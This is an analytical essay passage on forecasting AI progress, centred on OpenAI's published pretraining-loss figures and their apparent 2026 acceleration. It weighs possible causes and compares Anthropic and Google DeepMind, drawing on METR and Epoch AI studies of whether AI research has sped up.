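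*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also proposes a theory that these curves arise because training selects among a model's strategies. If the theory holds up, it might give developers a better reason to prefer one formula over another. It would also have to work for much more varied training than anyone has used to test these laws. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心, while Khatri and colleagues tested mathematics and a mixture of mathematics and code. Their small-batch runs kept improving on the held-out problems after scores on separate benchmarks had stopped rising.

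## The 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A company can forecast its next model from experiments on smaller ones, but outsiders usually have to extrapolate from a trend over time. In November 2026, OpenAI published enough figures for anyone to check how well such extrapolation would have predicted its pretraining loss.

### OpenAI's figures

Developers rarely disclose their pretraining losses, partly because competitors can use them to compare progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's anyway, as a first step toward using loss in shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would stop at certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could better understand and monitor its models.

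The figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Recent models have gone below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

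Cotra and Denain, of the research organization METR, plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. At that point, the yearly decline in loss increased from about 0.022 to about 0.156.

Suppose the loss was 0.88 at the bend, about the level of GPT-4.5, and the new rate continues until February 2027, a year later. The loss would then be 0.724, whereas the old trend would put it at 0.858. The difference of 0.134 is about six times the decline the old trend predicted. That is an error of about 19%, whereas Choshen and colleagues typically got within 4% when they forecast a large model's loss from smaller models in the same family. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as Raschka does in explaining the measure, the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token would be 14% higher than the old trend implied.

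The new rate is uncertain because few models came after the acceleration. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from about 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even with a fourfold speed-up, the loss after a year would be 0.066 lower than the old trend predicted, a gap three times the decline that trend had predicted.

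The earlier decline was also uneven. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss fell by 0.08, more than three and a half years' worth of decline at the average rate. Over the next two years or so, between GPT-4 and o3, it fell by only 0.008. Extending the trend in 2023 would have greatly overestimated the decline over the next two years, while extending it in 2025 would have greatly underestimated the decline in 2026.

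### Why the break doesn't refute scaling laws

Dates don't appear in a scaling law, so a change in the yearly rate can't contradict it.

Suppose that with a certain recipe, every doubling of training compute lowers the loss by 0.022, although in reality the gain shrinks as models grow. A developer who doubles compute once a year will see the loss fall by 0.022 a year, which was OpenAI's old rate. If the same developer then multiplies compute by 137 in a single year, or about seven doublings, the loss will fall by 0.156. A plot of loss against date would bend sharply downward that year, even though the same scaling law correctly predicts the loss in both cases.

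The developer might instead find a new recipe that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute. At equal compute, this recipe would lower the loss by 0.073, as much as 3.3 doublings of compute would. The old law would still hold for the old recipe. Using the new recipe with about 14 times as much compute would produce the whole drop of 0.156.

A scaling law is refuted if a larger model trained with the same recipe gets a different loss from the one the law predicts. OpenAI ran this test for GPT-4, and the prediction held up. Its new chart can't test a scaling law because it gives release dates but not training compute. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Compute would be enough to explain the acceleration if the models from before and after the bend lay on one smooth curve, but if the recent ones lay below it, OpenAI must have improved its recipe.

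### What might have caused it

The bend could come partly from how the loss was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern. A post on Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt that he is right, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed tokenizers with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the newer tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so the chart would understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and make the old trend look flatter than it was. However, this is unlikely to have produced a bend in 2026, two years after the switch.

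Ord's other objection is that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are in general. Ivanov has some evidence against this. He measured open models' losses on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that losses on the three categories were strongly correlated. But correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker, and OpenAI's test uses code from only one company. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the same series for ordinary prose.

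In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation specific to OpenAI, which is that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated improvements, and then use its idle computing capacity. gw considers this the default explanation and criticizes METR's analysis for omitting it.

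The timing fits well, although gw had to guess which model was which from the labels on OpenAI's chart. If gw is right, much of the drop came from OpenAI catching up, which it can do only once. The rate of 0.156 a year would then predict 2027 as poorly as the old rate predicted 2026.

AI systems may also have sped up the research. This explanation overlaps with that of better algorithms, since an AI agent can find a better algorithm. The speedup could also have happened alongside everything gw describes. The table lists results that would help separate the possible causes.

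| Possible cause | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Training data closer to the test text | A much smaller bend on other kinds of text |
| More compute | Old and new models on one curve of loss against compute |
| Better algorithms | The new recipe beats the old one on the same data with the same compute |
| Better data | The old recipe improves when it gets the new data |
| AI help with research | Records of which changes AI systems proposed or tested, and what each change contributed |

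OpenAI could fill in most of this table, but outsiders can't. They also can't tell from the public record whether the gains came from understanding or from search. During the two years of research, OpenAI's researchers may have worked out why earlier large runs had disappointed them and fixed the cause, or they could equally have tried thousands of changes on small models and kept the ones that helped. Raschka expects some future gains to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to put in the training data, which developers currently do mostly by experiment. The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's predictions about particular changes, made before the large runs, and its reasons for them.

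### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

An explanation based on OpenAI's history would look weak if every developer's loss curve had bent in the same month. In December, Kaplan replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's loss curve. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, explains that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the losses themselves.

According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's account rather well, because a stall at one company would make its recovery look especially sharp even if something else was speeding up progress at both. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's curve ends with an unreleased model from November whose loss is markedly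 lower.

Anthropic's statements also suggest that computing power wasn't the main cause there. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is still up to 170 times as many as Chinchilla took. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models, and that some had advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years.

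However, a limit of 10^26 operations doesn't show how fast Anthropic's compute was growing. "Algorithmic progress" is also hard to quantify, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some better methods gain value as compute grows. Kaplan's claim is about capabilities, which include the results of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly explain a drop in pretraining loss.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* looked at the causes more directly. It used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the summary in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast, and METR guessed that this was mostly because of AI. Growth in training compute had not sped up. METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the details.

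METR had been hard to convince in May 2026, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models (METR, 2026). It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such things accurately. The October assessment was presumably based on better evidence, but so much of it is redacted that outsiders mostly have to trust METR's judgment.

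Davidson points out that if AI did not cause the faster progress, either Anthropic put more of something else into research, such as staff or computing power for experiments, or improvements had become easier to find. He also thinks the result counts against the most extreme view of compute as a bottleneck, which holds that extra research labor barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. The result does not rule out more moderate versions of that view.

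A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) draws a different conclusion from much the same data. According to the comment, OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later. In 2024 nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough yet.

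dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had rejected a jump with no change of slope, but not this combination. A few points on a chart can't decide between a doubling caused mostly by AI, a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning, and a bigger model with a milder acceleration. These explanations imply quite different things about 2027.

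Google DeepMind's statements are also hard to explain simply. In October 2026 it reported that its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, and in November it credited AI help with some of its recent gains. Both could be true if AI help was making up for improvements that had become harder to find, or if it had come too recently to change the trend.

### How far a calendar trend can be trusted

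Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested date-based forecasts more systematically. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It then checked each curve's forecasts against models released over the following months, added another data point and repeated the process. It ranked the curves by the accuracy of these forecasts, not by how closely they fitted the whole record.

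On three of four measures, the best forecasts within six months came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves forecast scores nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

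The winning forecast used both dates and knowledge of which models had been through a new kind of training, so a little knowledge about causes helped. But a forecaster could draw the second line only after the new models had appeared, and their arrival could not have been predicted from the first line. Even the date of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 90% faster afterward. On METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, the change came in October 2024, and progress became only 40% faster.

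When OpenAI's loss began to fall in February 2026, the trend did not change in either the Epoch index or a similar one from METR. METR researchers suggested a possible reason in December, in a note that Techkoll describes as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's usual reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long series of output tokens to work through a problem. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly at working through problems while the loss was flat, then more at predicting text when it began to fall. A score that combines both abilities could have risen steadily throughout.

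If that is right, extending the steady index was a good way to make short forecasts, even though its causes were changing and nobody had a theory of them. A forecaster who distrusted the trend because no one could explain it would have done worse. The loss series, however, is a reason to distrust unexplained trends, because its slow decline gave no sign of the acceleration that followed. Both series looked predictable at the start of 2026, and nobody could have told from the trends alone which would last.

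Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news, and thinks another rush of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. Knowing the right rate would not be enough to predict what a model with that loss could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.
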